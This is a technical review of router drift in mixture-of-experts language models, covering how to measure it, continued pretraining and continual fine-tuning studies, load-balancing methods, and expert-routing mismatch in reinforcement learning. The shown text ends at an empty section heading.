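Prompt and answer tokens can be routed very differently. Lee and colleagues compared average expert use on mathematics and code in Moonlight before fine-tuning. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern, was 0.438 for prompts and 0.788 for answers. An average over both would therefore depend partly on how long the answers were. For harmful prompts, it makes sense to report the tokens around the start of the answer separately, because the average overlap would still be 0.975 if five of 200 tokens switched to entirely different experts and the rest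 kept the same ones.

Averaging over layers can hide a change in the same way. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 MoE layers, if overlap falls from 1 to 0.5 in one layer, the average falls by only about 0.01. Thérien and colleagues plot their measures layer by layer, which avoids this problem.

Some training methods add a temporary bias to the router. Lee and colleagues remove theirs before measuring drift, because it pulls expert choices towards those of the starting model and would make drift look smaller than it is in the finished model. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, still uses its selection bias after training, so measuring drift without it would not reflect the routing users get.

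### The noise floor

A drift value is informative only if it exceeds the noise floor, which is the value the same measurement gives when nothing has changed. Running one checkpoint twice on the same text can give an overlap slightly below 1, because different batch sizes or processors may round intermediate results differently. The common bfloat16 number format can represent values between 1 and 2 only in steps of about 0.008, so rounding can reverse the order of two experts whose logits are closer than that. This noise should affect overlap more than KL divergence, as the switch from B to C did.

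Results also vary between training runs. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight with three random seeds for each of three main methods and two datasets. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.001 or 0.002 for top-k overlap, between 0.001 and 0.006 for community NMI, and at most 0.001 for total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

These figures show that average drift is repeatable, but they are not a numerical noise floor. Rounding could lower every run's overlap by a similar amount without increasing the spread between runs. Two runs could also have the same overlap with the starting model but have moved different tokens, which comparing the runs with each other would reveal.

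Community detection also adds randomness. When Lee and colleagues changed only the algorithm's random seed, the dispersion in NMI averaged 0.031 and reached 0.050. On mathematics, their results for ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with a load-balancing loss differ by 0.021, which is too little to interpret from a single run of the algorithm, even though the spread between training seeds is much smaller.

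### Measuring one fine-tuning run

For a single fine-tuning run, a developer could measure drift as follows:

1. Keep the starting checkpoint and the fine-tuned one. Save intermediate checkpoints at equal intervals if the timing of changes matters.
2. Prepare separate probe sets for the new task, general text and harmful prompts, with no examples from the training data. Several thousand tokens per set is a reasonable start, spread over many prompts because tokens from the same prompt are not independent.
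3. Fix the text in advance. To include answers, have the starting model write them once and feed the same answers to both models.
4. Remove any bias that only training uses, and keep any that the finished model uses. For every token and layer, record the logits, the scores that decide the selection, the selected routed experts and their weights.
5. Run the starting checkpoint again with a different batch size or processor and calculate every measure between its two passes. This gives the numerical noise floor for each probe set. If the budget allows, repeat the fine-tuning with other seeds.
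6. Calculate top-k overlap and KL divergence for each token, keeping prompts, answers and layers separate. Report the average and the most affected tenth of tokens, along with chance overlap. Add total variation distance and maximum routing imbalance if the balance of work matters.
7. Compare the probe sets. Drift well above the noise floor on the new task alone suggests a local change. If harmful prompts drift more than general text, check their margins before concluding that training affected them specially, and test refusals separately.

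## Routing changes in continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Much of a model's routing is in place long before fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues compared early checkpoints of OLMoE with the final one and found that, after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the top-8 expert choices already matched, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. In 2025, Kang and colleagues also found that routing stabilised early in their FLAME-MoE models.

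Both groups followed models through a single pretraining run. A router may settle partly because the kind of text it receives stays the same, so early settling is weak evidence about what happens when a developer switches the training data to German, code or instructions.

### Continued pretraining on German and code

Thérien and colleagues tested such a switch on four MoE models, each with about 2 billion parameters, about 500 million of them active per token. Two of the models resemble DeepSeek's, with one shared expert and 31 small routed experts per layer, of which the router selects three. The other two follow the older Switch Transformer design, with eight full-size experts and one selected per token. In each pair, one model used penalties in the training loss to spread tokens among experts. The other used Sinkhorn routing, which treats the allocation of tokens to experts as an assignment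 problem and solves it approximately. Thérien and colleagues also trained a dense model that needs about as much computation per token as the MoE models.

Thérien and colleagues trained every model on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of mostly German web text or mostly source code. The rest of the second stage was replay, which made up 40% of the German stage and 30% of the code stage. The 200 billion tokens included replay, so the German stage contained about 120 billion tokens of German. For comparison, they also continued training on German without replay.

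The table gives results for the penalty-balanced model with small experts, which was the strongest design. Loss measures prediction error on held-out text, so lower is better. The models in the "together" rows trained from scratch on all 600 billion tokens.

| Training | English loss | German loss | Code loss | English benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.653 | 3.370 | 3.715 | 55.59% |
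| English, then German with 40% replay | 2.690 | 1.099 | – | 53.61% |
| English and German together | 2.669 | 1.120 | – | 53.94% |
| English, then code with 30% replay | 2.699 | – | 0.924 | 53.70% |
| English and code together | 2.630 | – | 0.935 | 54.79% |

For a developer who already has the English model, continued pretraining takes a third as much compute as retraining from scratch and gives a similar result. After the German stage with replay, English loss rose by 0.037 in the MoE model and 0.066 in the dense one, so the router did not make forgetting worse. Thérien and colleagues think the MoE models forget less because they have more total parameters.

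Without replay, the same MoE model's English loss rose by 1.055. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model's English perplexity rose from 14.2 before the German stage to 14.7 with replay and about 41 without it.

Thérien and colleagues started these runs from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell at the end of pretraining, which reduced forgetting in every model they tested. Many developers can't do this because most open MoE models are available only as checkpoints from after that point.

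### Which layers changed

Thérien and colleagues compared routing before and after the second stage only in the penalty-balanced model with small experts, which has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. They measured router saturation, here the top-*k* overlap with the English-only checkpoint. It was lowest in the first layers, highest in layers 2 to 13, and slightly lower in the later ones. Saturation was 10 to 15 points lower in every layer in the German run without replay than in the run with 40% replay.

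Co-activation, meaning which pairs of experts ran together, followed a similar pattern. It changed most in layers 0 and 1, and slightly more in layers 13 to 23 than in the middle layers. Every continued model also had a spike in this change at layer 18. Vocabulary specialisation on English text fell in layers 0 to 4 but hardly changed in later layers. So in the later layers, the router sent tokens to some different experts, but it sent each vocabulary item to its usual main expert about as often as before. These changes may have affected mainly the second and third experts, or they may have depended on context and averaged out.

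The run without replay changed its routing most and also forgot most, so Thérien and colleagues suggested that large routing changes in early layers may be linked to forgetting. The comparison can't show that routing was the cause, because the experts in that run were also trained only on German throughout the second stage. The size of the routing change also doesn't match the amount of forgetting well. Removing replay lowered saturation by 10 to 15 points but made the rise in English loss 28 times as large. The model with 40% replay also rerouted tokens, most of all in its first layers, yet its English loss barely changed. Forcing the no-replay model to use its original expert choices would better test how much of the damage came from routing.

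### What "robust" means in these results

When the text changed abruptly from English to German, the penalty-balanced model briefly sent far too many tokens to some experts. The imbalance fell back within 500 training steps (about 1 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the second stage). Under Sinkhorn routing, the imbalance rose only slightly at the switch, but it stayed above the level the penalty-balanced model reached after recovering. Replay made the spike smaller, though this hardly mattered because the model recovered so quickly without it.

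The load also stayed balanced on the old English text. After the German stage with replay, the busiest expert in a typical layer took 4.05% of the load on English, compared with 4.84% in the model trained on both languages together. An even split would be about 3.2%. Without replay, balance on English was noticeably worse only in the first layer. Imbalance was greatest when a model received a kind of text it had never trained on, such as German in the English-only model.

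Based on these load figures, the losses and the benchmark scores, Thérien and colleagues call MoE models surprisingly robust to changes in the training data. But a model can do well on all three measures even if its tokens go to different experts than before. The load can also stay even when predictions get worse. In the no-replay run, English loss rose by more than 1, but the load on English text stayed nearly even.

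The results also can't show whether a model would still refuse harmful requests after further training. The pretrained models had no refusal training, and the English benchmarks covered common sense, reading, science and mathematics. Harmful requests would be a tiny share of any sample of web text, so in a model that had learned to refuse them, their routing could change completely with almost no effect on the average loss.

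### Models tuned on one task after another

Several groups have studied router drift by training a model on a series of tasks and then testing it on the earlier ones. Three of these studies use LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images and has a dense language model. The researchers froze the original weights and added LoRA modules as experts, with new routers to weight or choose between them. Because these routers were not pretrained, they can only drift from the routing they learned on earlier tasks.

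*SAME* distinguishes router drift from expert drift, in which training on later tasks overwrites what an expert could do. To measure router drift, it saved the router and experts after each of eight tasks, then ran the first task's test questions through every saved router. The pattern of expert use moved steadily away from the original. To test for expert drift, it froze each saved set of experts and retrained only the router on the first task's training data. This did not fully restore the first task's accuracy, and the gap widened with later tasks, so the experts must have changed too.

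This is good evidence of expert drift, but it doesn't measure how much router drift reduces accuracy. A retrained router can learn new ways to combine the altered experts, so it may recover more accuracy than the original routing would.

Some of the forgetting was also superficial. The multiple-choice answers in the first task, ScienceQA, are capital letters. After the baseline model had trained on the second task, the scoring rejected 70.6% of its semantically correct ScienceQA answers only because they were in lower case. In the retraining experiment, accuracy fell most sharply after the second and fifth tasks, whose answers are mostly lower case. Part of the apparent expert drift may therefore be a change in answer format.

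The remedy for router drift relies on the fact that a router update changes an old input's logits only to the extent that the old and new hidden states overlap. During training, the method keeps a running summary of the hidden states each router has received and finds the directions in which they are largest. It leaves updates along the other directions unchanged, because earlier inputs have almost no component in those directions. Among the main directions, it damps updates along the relatively weak ones, which it treats as important for earlier tasks. To protect the experts, the method also limits changes that would alter an expert's output on earlier inputs, and it temporarily freezes experts that matter for old tasks but contribute little to the current one.

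In an ablation on CoIN, a benchmark of eight tasks, average final accuracy started at 50.58. Adding the routing remedy raised it to 61.32, then limiting expert updates raised it to 65.89, and finally freezing experts raised it to 66.82. The routing remedy appears to help by far the most, but it was added first, so its measured gain includes any improvement that the later steps could also have produced on their own.

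The baseline is a bigger concern. Its score matches a published result for an existing method, MoELoRA, that *SAME* quotes from earlier work, so part of the 10.74-point gain may come from differences in set-up. *On Token's Dilemma* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only 43.93 for MoELoRA on the same benchmark. The *SAME* researchers ran every method themselves on TriGap, a ten-task benchmark, where their full method scored 46.53 and MoELoRA 44.45. That 2.08-point gain is the fairer comparison, though it doesn't show how much the routing remedy contributed.

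In *PASs-MoE*, Hou and colleagues recorded the routing weights for a fixed set of old inputs just after the model learned their task and again after all seven tasks. They measured router drift as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two recordings. The baseline's routing drifted more than their method's, and the baseline was less accurate on old tasks. This is a correlation between two training methods, so it doesn't establish which change caused the forgetting.

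Their ablation tries to separate the causes by adding one remedy at a time. Computing the routing weights from each expert's own response raised average accuracy to 46.31. To deal with expert drift, they then penalised changes to the parts of each LoRA module that earlier tasks had used most. This raised accuracy to 48.46 and reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 4.24 points to 2.15. The second gain doesn't come purely from protecting experts, because the routing weights are now computed from the experts' own matrices, and holding those matrices steady also holds the routing steady. Hou and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

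In Hou and colleagues' main set-up, every expert runs for every input. An expert's routing weight can shrink, but the expert never drops out as it could in a native MoE model (one pretrained with its own experts). When they switched the baseline to top-*k* selection, average accuracy was only 32.38, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 15.34 points, compared with 6.64 when all experts ran. Abrupt switching may be more damaging than gradual reweighting, although the two versions also differ in how many experts contribute to each answer.

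### Drift when the old experts are frozen

Zhao and colleagues largely removed expert drift by using a baseline that adds new LoRA experts for each task, along with new router rows to score them, and freezes all the old experts and rows. Its scores on the eight CoIN tasks still fell by an average of 16.67 points between learning each task and finishing the series.

A token's expert selection can still change when the old router rows are frozen, because new experts can outscore the old ones. In the running example, a new expert with a logit of 1.6 would displace B, at 1.5, without any change to the router rows for A to D. Training on the new task does not penalise the new rows for scoring highly on old inputs, and the new experts have never trained on those inputs.

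To find out which training tokens cause this, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on ScienceQA and then on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. They sorted the TextVQA tokens by comparing the highest logit among the new experts with the highest among the old. When they trained only on tokens for which the new experts' logit was clearly higher, the model learned the second task well and forgot little of the first. Training only on tokens for which the two logits were nearly equal taught the model little and still damaged the first task. The experiments measured accuracy, not how many tokens were rerouted, so attributing the forgetting to routing depends partly on knowing that the old experts could not change.

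The remedy is a rule that applies only during training. A token may use the new experts only if their highest logit exceeds the old experts' highest by a set margin, which is 20% of the larger of the two in the main experiments. All other tokens use only the old experts. Two added loss terms discourage the router from splitting a token between old and new experts and encourage it to use new experts where old ones score low. Average accuracy rose from 49.68 to 57.03, and forgetting fell from 16.67 points to 4.67. The rule produced most of the reduction in forgetting, lowering it from 15.44 to 7.04 after a load-balancing loss had lowered it slightly.

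According to the supplement to *On Token's Dilemma*, each task adds 16 experts, and the result holds for a larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, where forgetting fell from 14.23 points to 4.64. Adding replay to the remedy also helped, reducing forgetting to 1.55 points with a small store of old examples and to 0.64 with a store five times as large.

Ordinary fine-tuning adds no experts, so old tokens cannot move to experts that never processed similar text during pretraining. But a native model's existing experts compete in the same way. If training raises one expert's logits on a broad range of inputs, that expert can displace another whose logits have not changed.

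### Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of native models

The direct evidence on ordinary supervised fine-tuning is narrower than that on continued pretraining, and it does not support a typical figure for how many expert choices stay the same. Lee and colleagues measured the overlap between top-*k* expert choices before and after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, mainly in Moonlight. Total use of each expert stayed in a similar range under every method they compared, but the choices for individual tokens depended on how they trained the router. Each dataset covers only one subject, and a broad set of instructions might affect routing differently.

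Other measurements are less direct. Wang and colleagues found that many expert choices changed in merged models, but merging combines several sets of weights, so the result may differ a lot from a single fine-tuned model.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that the importance rankings of neurons inside the experts were much more stable after pretraining than during it. They scored each neuron by how strongly it activates, how much weight the router gives its expert, and how far its output can move the layer's result. They then compared the rankings between successive checkpoints of openly documented models, including OLMoE. The median rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.842 to 0.939 during pretraining and 0.997 to 0.998 during post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning.

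These correlations suggest that post-training barely changes the broad organisation of the experts. Each score sums a neuron's contributions over many tokens, so the correlations don't show that individual tokens were still routed to the same experts. The gap between pretraining and post-training may also reflect the amount of training between checkpoints.

Fine-tuning changed routing far more in one study outside language. *AME-TS* (2026) tracks routing consistency while MoE forecasting models are fine-tuned on M5, a retail sales dataset. In a standard MoE model, consistency fell from about 0.73 to 0.40. Another model had the same architecture, but its pretraining had linked experts to particular kinds of behaviour in the data. Its consistency fell only from about 0.90 to 0.84, even though the researchers removed this guidance for fine-tuning. These scores aren't comparable with top-*k*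 overlap in a language model, but they suggest that drift during fine-tuning depends partly on how the router was pretrained.

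## Load balancing when the training data changes

Many developers train MoE models with an extra rule that keeps the experts' workloads about equal. When the training data changes, this rule can itself cause router drift, because new data rarely suits every expert equally.

### Why developers balance the load

A layer whose experts run on several processors cannot finish until the busiest processor does. If a layer sends each token to 8 of its 64 experts, each expert would process 12.5% of tokens under an even load. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained small models with this layout and no balancing, and the busiest expert in a layer processed almost 90% of tokens on average. If each expert had its own processor, running the experts in such a layer would take about seven times as long as in a balanced one.

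Balance also affects how much of the model gets trained. When Muennighoff and colleagues pretrained a version of OLMoE without balancing, the first layer initially sent every token to the same expert. The model later began to use a second one, but the others took up memory and did almost nothing. The version with balancing had a lower loss after only a few billion tokens. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) also reports that routing collapsed onto fewer experts in models pretrained without balancing.

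### The load-balancing loss and the router z-loss

The usual remedy is a penalty added to the training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here *N* is the number of experts in the layer, $f_i$ is expert *i*'s share of the selections in a batch, and $P_i$ is its average routing probability over that batch. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.01 in OLMoE.

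Suppose a layer routes each token to one of four experts, and *f* and *P* are both (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The products $f_i P_i$ sum to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, so the penalty is 4 × 0.52 = 2.08 before multiplying by $\alpha$. At perfect balance, every *f* and *P* is 0.25 and the result is 1. Some papers define $f_i$ as the fraction of tokens routed to expert *i*. Perfect balance then gives *k*, the number of experts selected per token, which is 8 for OLMoE. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the paper uses.

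The counts $f_i$ have no useful gradient, so the penalty acts through the probabilities. For one token with routing probabilities *p*, in a batch of *T* tokens, Hou and Yurtsever's derivation gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{bal}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_i\Big(f_i - \sum_j p_j f_j\Big)$$

If the token's own probabilities are also (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the bracket is 0.18 for expert A and −0.42 for each of the others. Gradient descent lowers A's logit and raises the other three, including those of experts not selected for the token. With rescaled softmax weights, the main loss gives the logits of unselected experts no gradient. But the factor $p_i$ makes the balancing loss's gradient very small for an expert whose probability is near zero.

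The penalty reduces imbalance without eliminating it. If the data favour A, the main loss keeps raising A's logit, and the routing settles where the two gradients cancel. A larger $\alpha$ moves that point closer to an even load but increases the main loss.

Developers often add a router z-loss as well, which has a different purpose. It is the average over tokens of

$$\Big(\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}\Big)^2$$

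and it discourages large logits, which can cause numerical overflow. For the running example's logits of (2.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0.2), it is about 8.1. Adding 10 to every logit would change neither the softmax probabilities nor the selected experts, but it would raise the z-loss to about 165. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a z-loss with a weight of 0.001 made pretraining more stable and lowered the loss, while slowing training by about 2%. The z-loss doesn't stop one expert from taking most of the tokens.

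### Balancing with a selection bias

A selection bias, like the one in DeepSeek-V3, balances the load without a penalty. After each step, the training program adds a fixed amount to the bias of every expert with less than an equal share of the load and subtracts it from the bias of every expert with more.

These small steps add up. In the sigmoid version of the running example, C's score is about 0.015 below B's. With a step size of 0.001, C overtakes B after eight steps if B is overloaded and C is underloaded.

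### Why narrow data creates a conflict

When the training data is a broad mixture of text, a router can send mathematics mostly to some experts and code mostly to others while keeping the total load even. If every token in the batch is code, though, the router can balance the load only by spreading code across all the experts in the layer.

Routers can send far more tokens to some experts than to others, and balancing has to counteract this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ban&Pick*, found an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that processed 66.9% of the tokens in code tasks, compared with 6.25% if all experts were used equally. They argue that load-balancing losses keep tokens away from the most competent experts. To test whether using some experts more would improve results, they forced DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat to run one extra expert in each of three layers. Accuracy on Winogrande, a test of commonsense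 reasoning, rose from 71.67% to 74.39%. But they chose those experts by trying many candidates on the same benchmark, so the result probably overstates the benefit. They also did no fine-tuning.

Omi and colleagues argue that even in pretraining, uniform balancing wastes capacity by teaching several experts the same things. They replaced the usual balancing loss with a penalty that keeps the router's rows nearly perpendicular. Almost all experts stayed in use, and their models reached the same validation loss with about 36% fewer tokens. The penalty depends only on the router's weights, so it would not push tokens towards idle experts when the data is narrow. They tested it only in pretraining, so it is uncertain whether it would keep those experts in use during fine-tuning.

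### Abrupt and gradual changes of data

A developer can also introduce the new data gradually. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this on an OLMoE-style model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained it on 40 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 10 billion tokens, a quarter of them mathematics. In the abrupt version, the model trained only on web text until the last quarter of this second stage, then only on mathematics. In the gradual version, the share of mathematics rose steadily from zero to 100% over the last half of the stage. Both versions used a load-balancing loss with $\alpha$ = 0.01.

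The abrupt switch caused a sharp spike in the load-balancing loss, which subsided over about 80 steps, or roughly 340 million tokens. The gradual version had no comparable spike. The difference remained when both versions used the same constant learning rate, so the data schedule accounts for it. Thérien and colleagues saw a similarly brief spike when they switched from English to German.

The researchers also measured the load on held-out text at three points in the abrupt run. They used $N\sum_i f_i^2$, which is 1 when the load is even.

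| Checkpoint | Imbalance on web text | Imbalance on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 38 steps before the switch | 1.005 | 1.216 |
| 462 steps after the switch | 1.029 | 1.006 |
| End of training | 1.043 | 1.015 |

Before training switched from web text to mathematics, the router balanced web text almost perfectly across the experts but distributed mathematics unevenly. Training on mathematics evened out the load on mathematics and made the load on web text slightly less even. A load-balancing loss acts only on the current batch, so it does not preserve balance on text that is no longer in the training data.

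The abrupt run also changed which experts were busiest on mathematics more than the gradual run did. The researchers ranked the experts by the share of mathematics tokens each received, just before mathematics entered training and again at the end. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.30 in the abrupt run and 0.74 in the gradual one. The net movement was similar, with at least 15.6% of selections going to different experts in the abrupt run and at least 14.0% in the gradual one. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the data schedule, because the learning rate was constant in the abrupt run and fell in the gradual one. The figures are also totals for each expert, so they don't show which tokens moved.

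Smoother loads did not reliably produce a better model. The gradual schedule had some advantages in the MoE model when the learning rate was constant. But when the learning rate began to fall as mathematics data entered training, the abrupt schedule gave lower losses on both web text and mathematics.

### Balancing as feedback control

Hou and Yurtsever treat each expert's deviation from an equal share as an error for a controller to correct. They compare the load-balancing loss to proportional control, which responds to the current error and therefore produces a correction only while some error remains. A selection bias is a form of integral control, because it accumulates past errors and keeps changing until the imbalance is gone.

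The usual bias rule uses only the direction of the error, so an expert with no tokens gets the same increase as one that is 10% below its share. Hou and Yurtsever instead change the bias in proportion to the error, so the expert with no tokens gets ten times as large an increase as the other.

Hou and Yurtsever tested this rule on models with 2.25 billion parameters, trained from scratch for 16,500 steps on books and then 16,500 on code. Each half was about 0.54 billion tokens. The table shows results for the 64-expert version at the end of training. These are averages over six runs, except for the result without balancing, which comes from a single run. The token shares are converted from Hou and Yurtsever's load measure, and an even load would be 12.5%.

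| Balancing method | Busiest expert's share of tokens | Experts below a quarter of their fair share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 45.4% | 3.30 |
| Load-balancing loss | 28.4% | 0.2% | 3.29 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 22.5% | 0% | 3.31 |
| Bias, proportional steps | 17.5% | 0% | 3.30 |

With the proportional rule, the load briefly became uneven just after the switch because the rule's biases had fitted the books so closely, but it ended up more even than with any other method. Perplexity was almost the same for every method, even though nearly half the experts in the unbalanced model received few tokens. The runs may have been too short for underused experts to affect perplexity.

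Hou and Yurtsever then continued pretraining the released OLMoE-1B-7B on code, again for 16,500 steps. They measured forgetting on the general data mixture that the model had last trained on before the code.

| Balancing method | Busiest expert's share on code | Code perplexity | Old-mixture perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on code | – | 2.40 | 5.46 | 0.55 |
| None | 85.4% | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
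| Load-balancing loss, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | 67.9% | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 25.1% | 2.19 | 7.36 | 0.46 |
| Bias, proportional steps | 23.8% | 2.19 | 7.39 | 0.46 |

The model learned code equally well under all four methods, but it forgot more of the old mixture under the two that balanced the load best. The gap in old-mixture perplexity between the bias methods and no balancing grew to about 0.65 with twice as much training on code, and was about the same with five times as much. These are single runs, but the pattern recurred when Hou and Yurtsever first trained the model on the old mixture to let the biases settle.

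A stronger load-balancing loss was no better. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, it balanced the load about as well as the biases did, but perplexity was 2.25 on code and 7.60 on the old mixture.

### How the bias changes other prompts

Bias adjustments made for code also apply to poems, medical questions and harmful requests. To measure the effect, Hou and Yurtsever set the biases to zero after training and left every weight unchanged. With the proportional rule, perplexity on the old mixture fell from 7.39 to 7.20, slightly below the 7.23 of the model trained without balancing. In the runs that first trained on the old mixture, it fell from 6.28 to 6.14, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the unbalanced model's 6.07.

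Because the weights were identical, this is direct evidence that the changed routing made predictions worse. It also counts against Hou and Yurtsever's explanation for the extra forgetting. They suggest that balancing sent code tokens to experts that specialised in older material, and that training on those tokens overwrote what the experts had learned. If overwriting were the main cause, removing the biases should not have undone most of the damage.

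Hou and Yurtsever also measured how much a token's experts revealed about the subject of its text, using seven kinds of text. This mutual information was 0.141 before training on code and 0.137 after training without balancing. It fell to 0.110 with the load-balancing loss and to 0.074 with either bias rule. About half of the drop with the bias rules came from the six older kinds of text, which were not in the new data. The biases had pushed these subjects towards more similar sets of experts. Without the biases, the figure rose to about 0.11, but the load on code again became very uneven.

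The experiment did not include refusals. A harmful prompt would receive the same adjustments as any other text, and whether its experts changed would depend on its routing margins.

### When balancing appears worth keeping

An earlier comparison suggests that short supervised fine-tuning does not need a load-balancing loss. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE on about 608,000 instruction examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Without the loss, the model averaged 54.0 on seven benchmarks after the first stage and 57.7 after the second, compared with 52.8 and 57.1 with the loss. Almost half of the 1.2-point gap after the first stage came from one mathematics benchmark. On XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe prompts but answers safe ones that resemble them, the model scored 84.1 without the loss and 84.8 with it after the first stage.

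Experts did not become idle when the load-balancing loss was left out of fine-tuning. The measured loss fell slightly on the fine-tuning data, from 12.22 to 12.16, but rose on code from GitHub, from 13.85 to 14.85. These values are probably on the scale where perfect balance is 8. Muennighoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which one group found small gains from keeping the loss during fine-tuning and another found no clear benefit.

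Turning off the load-balancing loss therefore seems a reasonable default for a short run on a model that already uses its experts well. For the same reason, it also seems reasonable to keep a selection bias at its pretrained values, so that it doesn't adapt to a narrow dataset. This extrapolates from continued pretraining, since Hou and Yurtsever did not test their rule in supervised fine-tuning.

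Imbalance can do more harm when continued pretraining is long. After 2.7 billion tokens of code without balancing, 29% of the experts in Hou and Yurtsever's model still received less than a quarter of their fair share, compared with 0.6% with the load-balancing loss. The unbalanced model forgot no more than the balanced ones, so the reasons to balance here are speed and keeping all the experts trained. Replay should ease the conflict, since a varied batch can be balanced without spreading every subject over every expert. When Hou and Yurtsever trained on the old mixture alone, their bias rule evened out the load and left the mutual information almost unchanged, at 0.145 compared with 0.146 without balancing.

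## Routing changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to routing because it compares two copies of the model token by token. If the copies send a token to different experts, the probability assigned to that token can change sharply even when the model's weights have not changed.

### Two copies of the same model

In the rollout stage, one copy of the model writes the answers using software built for fast generation. Training software then runs a second copy on the same answers to recalculate each token's probability, and updates the weights. If the first copy gave a sampled token probability $\mu$ and the second now gives it $\pi_{\text{new}}$, the update multiplies the token's contribution by the importance ratio $\pi_{\text{new}}/\mu$. This corrects for the answer having come from a slightly different model. Many methods also clip the ratio, so that a token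 stops contributing once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training software computes using the weights that generated the answer. The first factor would be 1 if both programs did identical arithmetic, but they add numbers in different orders and often use different precision. The second factor reflects changes in the weights. Developers often split a large batch of answers across several updates, so later updates use answers from an outdated model. In asynchronous training, where generation continues during the updates, answers can be older still.

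A switch of experts between rollout and training can distort the probability ratio, the gradient, or both. Suppose the rollout copy runs experts A and B and gives a token probability 0.5. In the training copy, rounding puts C just ahead of B, and the token's probability is 0.2. The ratio is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 before any learning. The update also trains C, which did not help produce the token, instead of B. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, warns that such errors add up over many layers, tokens and training steps.

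The ratio does not reveal every switch. Jin and colleagues point out that if B and C happened to produce the same output, the ratio would stay at 1 even though the gradient went to a different expert. They call any disagreement between rollout and training "router drift", but some of that disagreement is rounding noise, so its size doesn't measure how far a model's routing has moved from its starting point.

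### How often the copies disagree

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that after each reinforcement learning update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, roughly 10% of the experts the router selected for the same answer were different.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how changing software affects routing. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then ran the same text through the model in another. Counting each token at each layer as one routing decision, about 10% of decisions differed. About 94% of tokens were routed differently in at least one layer, and the average token in about six of the model's 48 layers.

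The two 10% figures measure different things. Zheng and colleagues counted individual experts, while Ma and colleagues counted a routing decision as different if any of its eight experts changed. If a typical disagreement involved only one expert, about 1% of expert choices would have changed in Ma and colleagues' test. One update may therefore change routing considerably more than a change of software does.

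Even so, the software mismatch affected token probabilities. The KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was 0.00154 for this model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When Ma and colleagues forced the training software to use the rollout's experts, the divergence for the MoE model fell to 0.00075. This removed almost 90% of the gap between the two models, which is good evidence that routing caused most of it. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changed routing while holding the weights fixed. As the researchers added more noise to the routing, the token the model had originally ranked first fell further down the ranking.

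### Replaying the recorded experts

Ma and colleagues call their remedy Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. It works as follows:

1. During the rollout, the generation software records which experts each layer selects for each token.
2. The training software processes the same text and calculates its own router logits.
3. Each layer ignores its own top *k* and runs the recorded experts.
4. The layer calculates the routing weights from the current logits of those experts:

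$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S_{\text{rollout}}} e^{z_j}}$$

5. The update trains the recorded experts and, through their logits, the router.

In the running example, the rollout might record A and B, while the training copy's logits are (2.0, 1.44, 1.46, 0.2). The layer would run A and C without replay. Replay makes it run A and B instead, with weights of 0.636 and 0.364, close to the 0.622 and 0.378 used in the rollout. Replay therefore keeps the choice of experts the same but lets their weights change.

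An earlier version, which Zheng and colleagues used before developing Group Sequence Policy Optimization, records the experts that the training software selects with the old weights. It removes switches caused by updates but not those caused by the change of software, while R3 removes both.

The records take up space, and replaying them slows training. *Miles v0.1* stores one 32-bit integer per selected expert, which for Qwen3-30B-A3B comes to about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 31 megabytes for a 20,000-token answer. Ma and colleagues found that replay made training 3.45% slower. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports a slowdown of 1.9% on that system but 32% on veRL, the framework Ma and colleagues used, so the slowdown depends heavily on the implementation.

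### When replay helps

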